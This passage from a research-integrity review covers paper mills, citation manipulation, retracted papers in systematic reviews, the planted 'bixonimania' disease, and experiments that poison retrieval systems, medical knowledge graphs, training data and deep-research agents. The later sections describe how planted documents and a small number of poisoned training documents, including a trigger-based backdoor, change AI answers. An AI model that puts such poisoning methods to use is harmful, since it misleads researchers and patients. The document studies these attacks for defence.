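LLMs and other software also make it easier to produce papers in bulk from genuine data. A popular source is NHANES, a long-running US health and nutrition survey whose data anyone can download. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that each linked one factor in the survey to one health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

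Papers like these can mislead even if every calculation is correct. NHANES records hundreds of variables, and at the usual significance threshold about one in 20 unrelated pairs will look related by chance. Anyone who tests many pairs and publishes the hits will publish false findings. Twenty-eight of the papers each reported a factor associated with depression. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the 28 tests together, only 13 of the associations remained significant. Even this correction is lenient, because it leaves out unpublished tests that found nothing. Some papers also used only part of the available years without explaining why. Two linked the same inflammation index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020.

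The number of these papers had already risen about eightfold in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so chatbots can't have started the boom. Software packages that automatically download and analyse NHANES data are a likelier cause of the early growth, and LLMs may have sped up later growth by writing the text.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 36 health data sources. They extrapolated each source's publication trend from 2014 to 2022 and found nine sources with far more papers than expected. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times the 2022 figure and 11,577 above the projection. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using one American database of death records, 69% had "trends" in the title in 2025, up from 20% in 2022.

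The figure of 11,577 is not a count of fake papers, because some of the growth has legitimate causes, such as new data released by UK Biobank, one of the nine sources. The growth is also not confined to countries known for paper mills. Papers using TriNetX, another of the sources, increased mainly in the United States, where many came from medical schools.

Data sharing usually helps expose fraud, because other researchers can check the analysis. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, point out that people can also use open data to mass-produce papers with AI. A paper mill that uses a real public dataset doesn't need to invent results, so signs of fabrication such as duplicated images will not expose it.

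### Fraud or carelessness

A paper mill knowingly sells dishonest work, while an author who pastes in an LLM's reference without looking it up is careless but may have done the research properly. Either can leave the same invented reference in a paper, and in most cases the *Lancet* team could not determine which had happened. They found one pattern that suggests a mill. In 2025, a single surgical journal published 11 papers with the same two core authors and a total of 15 fabricated references. Most cases look different, and 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

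Zhao and colleagues also found unmatched references spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. They conclude that many authors accept an LLM's suggestions without checking them, and that a few bad actors are not responsible. This is convincing for three of the four collections. On SSRN, however, the share of papers with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points, so some heavily contaminated manuscripts seem to exist there.

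The authors' publication records are harder to interpret. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had caught up. This pattern would fit both inexperienced researchers who rely heavily on LLMs and people who had started buying papers.

Spick and colleagues also say it is hard to tell from the outside whether a mill produced a batch of formulaic papers or many individuals used LLMs in the same way. The better evidence of organised fraud comes from outside the text, such as an advertisement with a matching title, an image shared with unrelated papers, or editors who keep accepting one another's work. An invented reference on its own justifies asking the authors for an explanation. If the research is real, a correction may be enough, unless the conclusions depended on the invented source.

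## Citation cartels and bought citations

People commit citation fraud by adding references, mostly to real papers, to raise an author's or a journal's citation count. Invented references, by contrast, usually benefit nobody because the papers they name do not exist. Citation fraud could affect AI literature tools if they rank papers partly by citations, or if the LLMs behind them favor work that is already famous.

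### What a citation count is worth

According to Google Scholar, its ranking considers how often and how recently a paper has been cited, so a higher count can make a paper easier to find. Citation counts also matter for careers. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities about how they evaluate candidates for jobs and promotion. Most of the 574 who replied consider citations, and over 60% of those who do get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. The response rate was under 2%, so these percentages are rough.

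Journals compete on the impact factor, which divides a year's citations to a journal's articles from the previous two years by the number of those articles. The data company Clarivate calculates it and also publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. The Academic Ranking of World Universities uses this list, so universities gain from employing the researchers on it.

### Journals and researchers who cite each other

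Clarivate withholds the impact factors of journals with abnormal citation patterns, such as excessive self-citation and citation stacking, in which two or more journals cite each other at an unusually high rate. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals for self-citation and four for stacking. Among the 16, self-citations made up 49% to 92% of the citations in the impact factor. At 92%, self-citation raises a journal's impact factor to about 12 times what it would otherwise be.

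The four stacking journals form two pairs. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations counted in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal went to articles from the two years used to calculate it. In the other pair, the figures were 17% and 87%. The concentration in those two years is more suspicious than the 31% and 17% shares, although a young journal with few older articles would also show some of it. Clarivate told Retraction Watch (2024) that it does not presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing.

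The number of journals penalised fell from 33 in 2020 to 3 in 2022, then rose to 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Part of the 2024 rise came from adding 7,200 journals to the report. The 20 journals penalised in 2025 were only about one in 1,100 of those covered, but the list seems to include only extreme cases.

Since 2025 Clarivate has also left citations to retracted papers out of the impact factor, a change that affected 1% of journals, according to Retraction Watch (2025). It now excludes citations from retracted papers as well, according to its *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026). This should help against paper mills, which often cite their own output, as Scancar and colleagues note. But it works only after a retraction, and journals have retracted few mill papers.

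Clarivate also screens researchers for its Highly Cited Researchers list. It starts with people who wrote the most cited 1% of papers in each field and year, then removes candidates for reasons such as extreme self-citation, membership in a group whose members repeatedly cite each other, or an implausible number of papers. Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* reports that the company removed about 300 people in 2021 (4.5% of candidates) and 2,045 in 2024 (23%). In 2025 it removed 2,400 and kept 6,868, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025).

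Clarivate changed its screening during these four years, so the figures don't show that cheating grew eightfold. It began checking names against a database of retractions in 2022, and in 2025 it applied to everyone some criteria it had previously applied by hand to particular regions or fields. Also, 432 of the exclusions in 2025 were for publishing too many papers rather than for citation problems. Even so, about a quarter of the candidates identified by raw citation counts in 2025 failed the screening.

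Citation manipulation was such a problem in mathematics that Clarivate dropped the field from its list of highly cited researchers in 2023 and brought it back only in 2025, with a new filter. Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a small network of colleagues can push a minor topic to the top. The International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics responded with a joint report on fraudulent publishing. A European follow-up, *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025), summarises the report's core message as "when numbers become targets, they invite manipulation". *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) urges institutions to give much less weight to metrics and more to expert judgement in hiring and awards. Expert judgement has its own biases, but it can't be bought in bulk online as citations can.

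Some authors add citations under pressure. The European follow-up lists editors who press for extra references after accepting a paper, and *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes undue references added during peer review as one of the most common kinds of manipulation. Neither source gives a rate. An author whose paper depends on the person making the request has little reason to complain, so known cases are probably a small part of the total. Outsiders who investigate also take risks. Retraction Watch's *Editor-in-chief resigns amid probes of alleged citation manipulation, data errors* reports that a Swiss appeals court recently overturned a defamation conviction against a researcher who had identified dozens of conference proceedings with signs of citation manipulation.

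### Citations for sale

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether anyone can buy citations. They invented an author at an invented university and posted 20 papers written by ChatGPT under that name on preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations, all from those 20 papers. That made the author the 36th most cited researcher in the field of "fake news" on the site.

The team then contacted a business that advertised a citation-boosting service and bought 50 more citations. They cost $300, or $6 each, according to a summary on cef-cfr.ca, and appeared within 33 to 40 days. They came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although the papers were about politics and fake news. In each of the five, at least 69% of the listed references were never cited in the main text. Other researchers seem to have been customers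 too. All five papers cited the same 18 papers by one of them.

One purchase shows that the trade exists but not how large it is. To look for more, the team devised an index of how much a scientist's citations come from papers that cite them many times. They took the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the scientist at least *n* times, then multiplied it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. If 40 papers each cite a scientist at least 40 times and together supply 10% of the scientist's citations, the score is 40 × 0.1 = 4. In a database of over 200 million papers, no Nobel laureate scored above 2. Four scientists involved in public scandals over publishing or citations all scored above 5, and 485 scientists scored 5 or more.

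Those 485 deserve a closer look, but the index cannot prove misconduct. The team chose the four known cases because their scandals were public, so those cases show that the index can pick out serious offenders, but not how often it would flag somebody innocent. A pioneer whose papers others often cite together could also score highly.

Selective indexes such as Scopus are less exposed. The team examined five suspicious Google Scholar profiles and found that, on average, 96% of the citations from each author's peak year were missing from Scopus, against 43% for comparable authors. But Scopus does not guarantee protection, since most of the paper-mill advertisements mention it. The evidence behind Google Scholar's counts also disappears over time. About 32% of the articles that cited the five authors were no longer on their original servers, but Google Scholar still counted them.

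*The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) showed that fabricated papers could raise the citation counts of real researchers and journals. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) says the site appears to have done nothing about the problem since, even after a cat named Larry became its most highly cited cat.

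LLMs make it easier to produce papers that exist only to cite others. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found that a preprint citing her work was a reworded copy of one of her own, with six authors who did not exist and many irrelevant references. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, she and her colleagues traced 15 such fakes on the preprint server SSRN, all citing the same conference paper. Only four of that paper's 91 citations at the time came from the two main computing publishers. SSRN has since removed all 15 fakes.

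It is unclear who made the fakes. The researcher who gained the most denies any involvement and asked the servers to take them down. O'Brien's colleagues accept that somebody could use fake citations to discredit a rival, and at $6 each this would not cost much. A suspicious citation count is therefore weaker evidence against the researcher it favours than a hidden instruction is against a manuscript's author. The publishers' association ALPSP (2026) says paper mills are also starting to sell citations, and suggests that LLMs may be reducing the demand for paid writing.

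### References that exist only in metadata

Some manipulated citations appear only in a paper's registered metadata. Publishers usually register a new article's title, authors and reference list with Crossref, an agency whose records many citation databases use. Crossref does not check the list against the article.

Besançon and colleagues became suspicious of an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Google Scholar, which gathers much of its data differently, showed no citations. They traced the citations to three journals from one Indian publisher and compared the number of references on each article's web page with the number registered at Crossref. At least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references (9.1%) were surplus, in 230 of the 3,506 articles. One article listed seven references but had 47 registered.

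Carelessness explains some of the surplus, such as one article whose 27 references were registered four times, but it does not explain why two authors gained 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations. The evidence of manipulation is therefore strong, though 5,978 is not a count of deliberate fakes.

The same comparison showed that the database Dimensions had lost at least 41% of the genuine references. The abstract puts the loss at 56%, but that figure is the number of references Dimensions held divided by the number registered at Crossref. Lost references may distort citation counts more than fraud does, at least in these journals.

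Nobody has measured how common the practice is. A follow-up, *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025), says it might be very limited. The false records in the original case have apparently been corrected, according to ASBMB Today. Neither a reviewer nor an LLM could have caught them by reading the papers, because the references were not in the text.

### Do AI tools favour highly cited work?

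LLMs that suggest references from memory tend to favour highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examines references produced by ten models. Among the references that exist, the median paper had 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100.

The gap probably overstates the bias, because human authors also cite famous papers far more than obscure ones. A fairer comparison is with the references people choose. Algaba and colleagues made roughly that comparison in 2025, and their paper's title refers to a "heightened citation bias" in LLMs compared with human citation patterns. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises their results as showing that the models strongly favoured highly cited and recent papers, prestigious venues and shorter titles.

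Some of this preference may be a side effect of accuracy. In the ten-model audit, the two models that invented references most often also had the lowest median citation counts for their real references. Models probably recall well-known papers better, so a model that mostly cites them makes fewer mistakes.

Bought citations may not influence an LLM's memory. A model learns about a paper from text that discusses or lists it, and a few extra mentions in obscure articles would add little to the hundreds a well-known paper already has. Inflated counts are more likely to matter in a retrieval system that ranks by citations. If its developer took the counts from a database built on Crossref, the system could also pick up references that exist only in metadata. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a tool gives to citations unless the developer discloses it.

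None of these studies tested whether bought citations changed an AI tool's answer. The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought would have been a weak test. They came from only five papers, so no single paper could gain more than five citations, and the purchase did much more for the invented author's total. That suits customers who want a better profile for a job or promotion, but not somebody who wants to change an AI tool's answers.

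A developer could privately test whether inflated citation counts change a tool's answers by running the same queries on the same papers, once with accurate counts and once with inflated ones. Until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to suspect an effect in tools that rank by citations, but its size is unknown.

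## Fake and retracted papers in literature reviews and AI answers

Fake papers do the most damage when people use them as evidence, as can happen in systematic reviews, whose authors use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question and then combine the results. Doctors and governments rely on these reviews. One team has counted how many of them used retracted paper-mill articles, and other researchers have tested whether AI tools warn users about retracted papers.

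### Contaminated reviews written by people

Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, searched the reference lists of 200,000 life-science systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 for the 10,409 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database linked to paper mills. They found 618 valid citations in 512 reviews. After reading those reviews, they classed 299 (0.15% of the 200,000) as contaminated, with 385 citations between them. These reviews had used the retracted papers as evidence, either in a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies' results) or to support the findings in a written summary.

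Most of the 299 reviews used only one mill paper, although one used 13. Oncology had the most contaminated reviews (48), which is unsurprising because many cancer papers resemble mill products. The yearly number of contaminated reviews rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024. It probably fell because the newest reviews cite newer papers, which journals have had less time to retract.

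In January 2023, a US federal rule added all types of uterine cancer to the official list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule cited a review that had used at least five retracted papers from paper mills. Tang and Cai did not examine how much officials relied on that review, so it is unclear whether the rule would have been different without it.

### What a retraction check could have caught

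Checking every reference for retractions on the day of publication would have caught at most about a third of the citations to paper-mill papers in Tang and Cai's data. They compared the date of each review with the date the journal retracted the mill paper. Of the 385 citations, 124 (32%) were in reviews that came out after the retraction. The other 261 (68%) were in reviews that came out before it, when there was no notice to find.

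A check made while writing would have caught fewer than that, because authors usually finish their search months before the review comes out, and a journal may retract a paper in between. Only 13 citations came more than 500 days after the retraction, which gave the authors and the journal plenty of time to notice. Some of the other 111 probably involved papers that had not yet been retracted when the authors chose them.

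The 32% is also too high as an estimate for mill papers in general, because the study could include only papers that journals eventually retracted. Suppose that for every citation Tang and Cai found, there was another to a mill paper that no journal has retracted. A check could still catch only 124 citations, which would be 16% of the new total of 770.

Most of the problem therefore has to be fixed after publication. Tang and Cai recommend that journals correct or retract reviews that relied on retracted mill papers. They also recommend screening references during peer review, although screening against known retractions would have the same limit of about a third.

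### Why 0.15% is a minimum

Tang and Cai could match only papers that somebody had already identified as bad. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retractions, calls the number of retractions a measure of "cleanup", according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). It does not measure how many bad papers remain.

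The true share of contaminated reviews could be many times 0.15%. By a widely quoted estimate, about 400,000 papers resemble mill products, about 38 times as many as Tang and Cai could search for. If reviewers had used the rest just as often, nearly 6% of the reviews would be contaminated. This calculation is too rough to serve as an estimate, because the retracted papers may be unusual. Retractions may be concentrated in certain publishers or fields, for instance, and many mill papers are on subjects that have few systematic reviews.

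Other gaps also make the count too low. Tang and Cai matched references by their digital identifiers, so they missed references without one. Limits on database access kept them from analysing about 40,000 further reviews. They also left out retracted papers that did not come from paper mills, such as those by individual scientists who invented data.

A contaminated review can still reach the right conclusion, and Tang and Cai did not assess whether any conclusions changed. In a meta-analysis, the effect of a fake study depends on its weight in the average and how far its result differs from the others. If a fake study has 5% of the weight and reports an effect twice as large as the average of the other studies, it raises the combined estimate by 5%, which would rarely matter. If it has a third of the weight, it raises the estimate by 33%. Since 256 of the 299 reviews used just one mill paper,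 many of the conclusions may have survived, but checking this would require recalculating the results without the fakes.

### Whether LLMs know that a paper has been retracted

An LLM can identify a retracted paper from its training data or by looking the paper up while answering. These two abilities need separate tests.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. The papers had all attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave most of the papers high marks. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, only five reports mentioned that a paper was part of a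 controversy.

The model might have been able to identify some of the retractions but not mentioned them, because the team had asked about quality. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three open models directly whether each of 161 of the same well-known papers had been retracted. All 161 had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no web access and were given each paper's title and abstract. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. For 125 of the 161 papers, none of the models recognised the retraction.

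These are famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on an obscure paper-mill article. But the wording of the question may have lowered the scores. Thelwall told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, as if they had only checked for a label instead of drawing on their training data.

When the models did report a retraction, their answers often included made-up details. Gemma 3's answer gave data fabrication and poor reproducibility as the reasons for a famous superconductivity paper's retraction. The reasons given in the real notice were that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and that others had doubted its resistance data.

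When the models saw the titles and abstracts of ordinary papers from eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. Thelwall concludes that it seems safe to ignore such claims. That is reasonable for claims known to be false, but a reader normally doesn't know which ones are. The models reported a retraction for about 15% of the retracted papers, over 200 times the rate for sound ones. If two papers in 1,000 have been retracted, roughly one claim in three would be correct. That is too few to trust a claim without checking it, but enough to justify looking at the publisher's page.

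### Tools that can search

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Three of them (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) are literature tools built for research. The team used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five that journals had retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

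| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic answers without a warning (of 15) | Questions where repeating changed the mark (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
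| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The middle column is the most relevant to ordinary users, who ask about a topic and have no reason to suspect any particular paper. The nine tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 43 of 135 cases (32%). The rate was 44% for the three research tools and 26% for the six general ones.

The zeros in the first column may overstate how badly the tools did, because a paper counted only if the tool got all five answers right. A tool that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right for only about a third of the papers. A tool also got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction, which seems fair because many sound papers are heavily criticized.

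The middle column, by contrast, may make some tools look better than they are. When a tool left out the retracted paper because it never found it, the team still counted the answer as correct. Copilot's low figure could therefore reflect good judgement or a poor search. Labenbacher and colleagues later ran a similar search for papers that had not been retracted, and the tools found them in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions of the tools.

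Surprisingly, the tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest this is because several of them rely on databases that do not regularly add new retraction notices, but they did not test this. The comparison is only tentative because it covers three research tools and 15 papers, 13 of them medical. The differences among the general tools are too small to rank them. Paid versions may do better, and all nine tools have had more than a year of updates since the study.

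Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might well paste a reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers have been retracted, since checking references one by one is slow. The site's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that this does not work reliably either.

### Bixonimania, a disease invented to test chatbots

Retracted papers at least have a notice that a tool could find. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tested how chatbots handle a fake without one. She and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They posted two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relies partly on a feature in *Nature*.

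The first blog post dates from March 2024 and the first preprint from 26 April. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May under the names of three invented authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. Its "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Anybody who read the whole paper would have seen that it was a joke, but this is less obvious from the abstract, where the clearest clue is a reference to skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI.

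Chatbots were repeating the claims by April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these replies answered questions that used the invented name, for which the planted documents were probably the only material a search could find. The more worrying replies were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

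Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how material on the web passes through an LLM's training into its answers, but the earliest replies more likely came from live web searches. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, and chatbots were already describing bixonimania in April 2024. The second preprint did not exist yet, and the first had been online for a few days at most, so some of the answers may have come from the blog posts alone. The case is therefore good evidence that chatbots repeated planted claims, but weaker evidence that they did so because of the preprints' scholarly format.

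The claim also appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published there in November 2024, reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. It also says that research on the mechanism is "underway", although the preprint only calls for such research. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. According to the newsletter aicentral, an inquiry from *Nature* prompted the retraction, and nobody involved in publishing the article had caught the error.

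Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who use AI tools to compile references without checking them. That may be what happened, but nobody has published evidence of it in this case. An author who found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only the abstract could have written the same sentence.

In May 2026 a viral thread exaggerated the story by claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The same newsletter points out that 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions people ask ChatGPT each day. No one has counted how many users the chatbots misled.

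### Was it right to plant a fake disease?

According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, Osmanovic Thunström chose a mild condition, consulted an ethics adviser first and picked a name that doctors would find absurd, since "mania" is a psychiatric term. These precautions kept the risk low, but the people who asked chatbots about sore eyes had not agreed to take part, and some may have had a real illness that needed attention.

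The decision to leave the preprints up is harder to defend. Reuther (2026) raises the question in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* but does not answer it. The second preprint stayed online without a warning label for 23 months, and the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its feature. Within weeks of the start, the team had evidence that chatbots were repeating the claims. If they had asked the server to withdraw the preprints then, they would probably have spared Banchhor and colleagues a retraction. They would also not have learned that a journal would publish the claim, which was arguably their most important finding. That finding is valuable, but the team got it by letting a claim they knew was false enter other researchers' work.

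### Comparing people with AI tools

The 0.15% figure for human reviews and the 32% figure for AI answers are not comparable. Tang and Cai counted contaminated reviews on every life-science topic, and most of those topics may have had no retracted mill paper to find. Their data also do not include reviewers who came across a retracted paper and left it out. Labenbacher and colleagues asked only about topics that they had built around a retracted paper. Ten of their 15 papers were also among the most cited retracted papers of all time, so a tool would have had trouble avoiding them. A fair comparison would give people and AI tools the same topics and count the retracted papers that each used without a warning, which neither study did.

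About two-thirds of the human citations came before the retraction, when nobody could have looked it up. But journals had already retracted all 15 papers when Labenbacher and colleagues ran their tests, so a tool that checked a current list of retractions could have excluded or flagged all of them. The tools' failures in those tests are therefore easier to fix than the human ones. Checking for retractions would not catch mill papers that no journal has retracted, and the tests did not include any.

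People and chatbots also did similarly badly on bixonimania. Three authors, a peer-reviewed journal and three of the most widely used chatbots all accepted a source that a careful reader would have rejected.

A journal can attach a correction notice to a published review, but later papers may already have built on it. The five reviews that Tang and Cai found most contaminated had each been cited by 16 to 23 other publications. A chatbot's answer usually has no public copy, so nobody can attach a correction to it or trace who relied on it. However, a developer can change all of a chatbot's future answers at once, and several chatbots began to describe bixonimania correctly after the *Nature* feature appeared.

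## Experiments with planted documents

The bixonimania case shows that chatbots can repeat a planted claim, but not how often they do or what makes it more likely. Researchers have measured this by adding false documents to the collections that AI systems search, mostly in closed tests so the public never saw them. The rate of false answers ranged from about 10% to over 90%, partly because the teams set up their tests differently, especially in how many genuine sources the false document competed with.

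### Selection and acceptance

A planted document has to get past two stages to change an answer. The retrieval system must select it from everything else in the collection, and the LLM must then accept its claim over what the other selected documents report. The chance of a false answer is the product of the two:

chance of a false answer = chance of selection × chance of acceptance once selected

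*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) measured the selection and answering stages separately. Korn added one false passage per question to about 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia and put 921 questions to GPT-5-mini. In the most basic system, the LLM answered from the ten passages that best matched the question. When the false passage was ordinary prose, the system selected it for about 62% of the questions. When it selected the false passage, it gave the false answer to 49% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The overall rate of false answers was 30.7%, close to the product of those two rates. The system selected passages crafted to mislead it almost every time, and they produced false answers to 81.9% of the questions.

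The best-known early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), mostly tested whether planted texts would be selected. It targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an LLM answers from retrieved documents, and reports a 90% success rate after planting five texts per question in a database of millions. As Korn points out, the system passed only five texts to the LLM, so the planted ones could take every place, leaving the LLM no true document to prefer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly argues that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

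Some research tools have no second stage. Biomedical knowledge graphs link drugs, genes and diseases according to what papers report, and researchers use them to look for new treatments. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built one from about 3.8 million papers and tested the effect of one false abstract written by an LLM. It moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tried from the top 1,000 to the top ten. A graph that counts every abstract as evidence cannot weigh one against another. Most possible drug–disease pairs also have few papers connecting them, so a single abstract can be a large part of the evidence.

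### Poisoning a model's training data

A planted document sits in a collection that the system searches when somebody asks a question, so removing the document normally removes the problem. Poisoning training data puts false text into the material an LLM learns from, which changes the model itself. The model can then repeat the falsehood without retrieving anything, so the reader has no reference to check, and deleting the original text has no effect until the developer trains a new model.

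In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that developers have used to train LLMs. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to repeat medical errors. These models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical LLMs, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

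According to the study's supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed papers and abstracts, so the scholarly record is the main source of medical knowledge for a model trained on it. Paper mills have probably produced far more than one in 100,000 biomedical papers, but their output is spread over many subjects, while Alber and colleagues aimed their misinformation at a chosen set of medical concepts. The experiment therefore does not show that existing mill papers have made LLMs worse at medicine.

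A percentage may also not be the right measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack at every size. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have taken about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

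These documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. Nothing else in the training data contradicts an invented trigger, whereas a false claim about a common drug competes with every accurate text about that drug. Changing what a model states about a well-studied subject could therefore take many more documents, and the number might well grow with the amount of accurate text. The backdoor result may be a better guide for subjects that the training data barely mentions, but Souly and colleagues did not test false findings.

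### Deep-research agents

Many of the 2026 experiments test deep-research agents, which plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report with references. These agents read more than a chatbot does, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps them resist a single false document.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents, each with three different LLMs, on 100 research tasks covering a range of subjects. They added false documents to the agents' search results. No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one. Planting two to five documents raised the figure only slightly, to between 58% and 61%. The team counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion, not those that mentioned it to reject it.

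With three planted documents, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like scientific papers, 44.0% when they looked like news articles and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The agents evidently gave some weight to the format of a paper, although format is not evidence that the content is true.

These rates mainly measure how often agents accept planted documents, because Zhu, Li and colleagues put the documents where the agents would look. The same is true of their test of Google's Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. An agent may reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it found online.

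The agents could also have identified the planted documents as misleading. Five LLMs with web search had checked every document beforehand, and the team kept only those that all five classed as misleading. The agents either did not check the documents or did not act on what they found. Because the experiment excluded fakes subtle enough to pass such a check, it can't show how much harder those would be to detect.

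*DRNOISE* (2026) tests something closer to a conflict between sources. Each of its 100 tasks is a factual question, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. No true document states the answer, but two separate sets of records lead to it. The experimenters then added one ordinary-looking report that directly stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

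GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task, but it made an average of 4.5 searches when the false report was present, instead of 7.1. It seems to have stopped searching once it found something that looked like an answer. When the experimenters gave it all the records at once, it got 91 of 100 tasks right despite the false report, so it could usually work out which source was wrong when it had all the evidence.

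Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, planted data instead of text. They told AI agents to research five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, without telling them which data to use. For each topic, they altered a genuine dataset and made the altered version appear to the agents as a public dataset. Over 450 runs, the agents retrieved the altered dataset 84% of the time, and 49.6% of all runs (about 59% of those in which an agent found the dataset) ended in the false conclusion with no caveat. Agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

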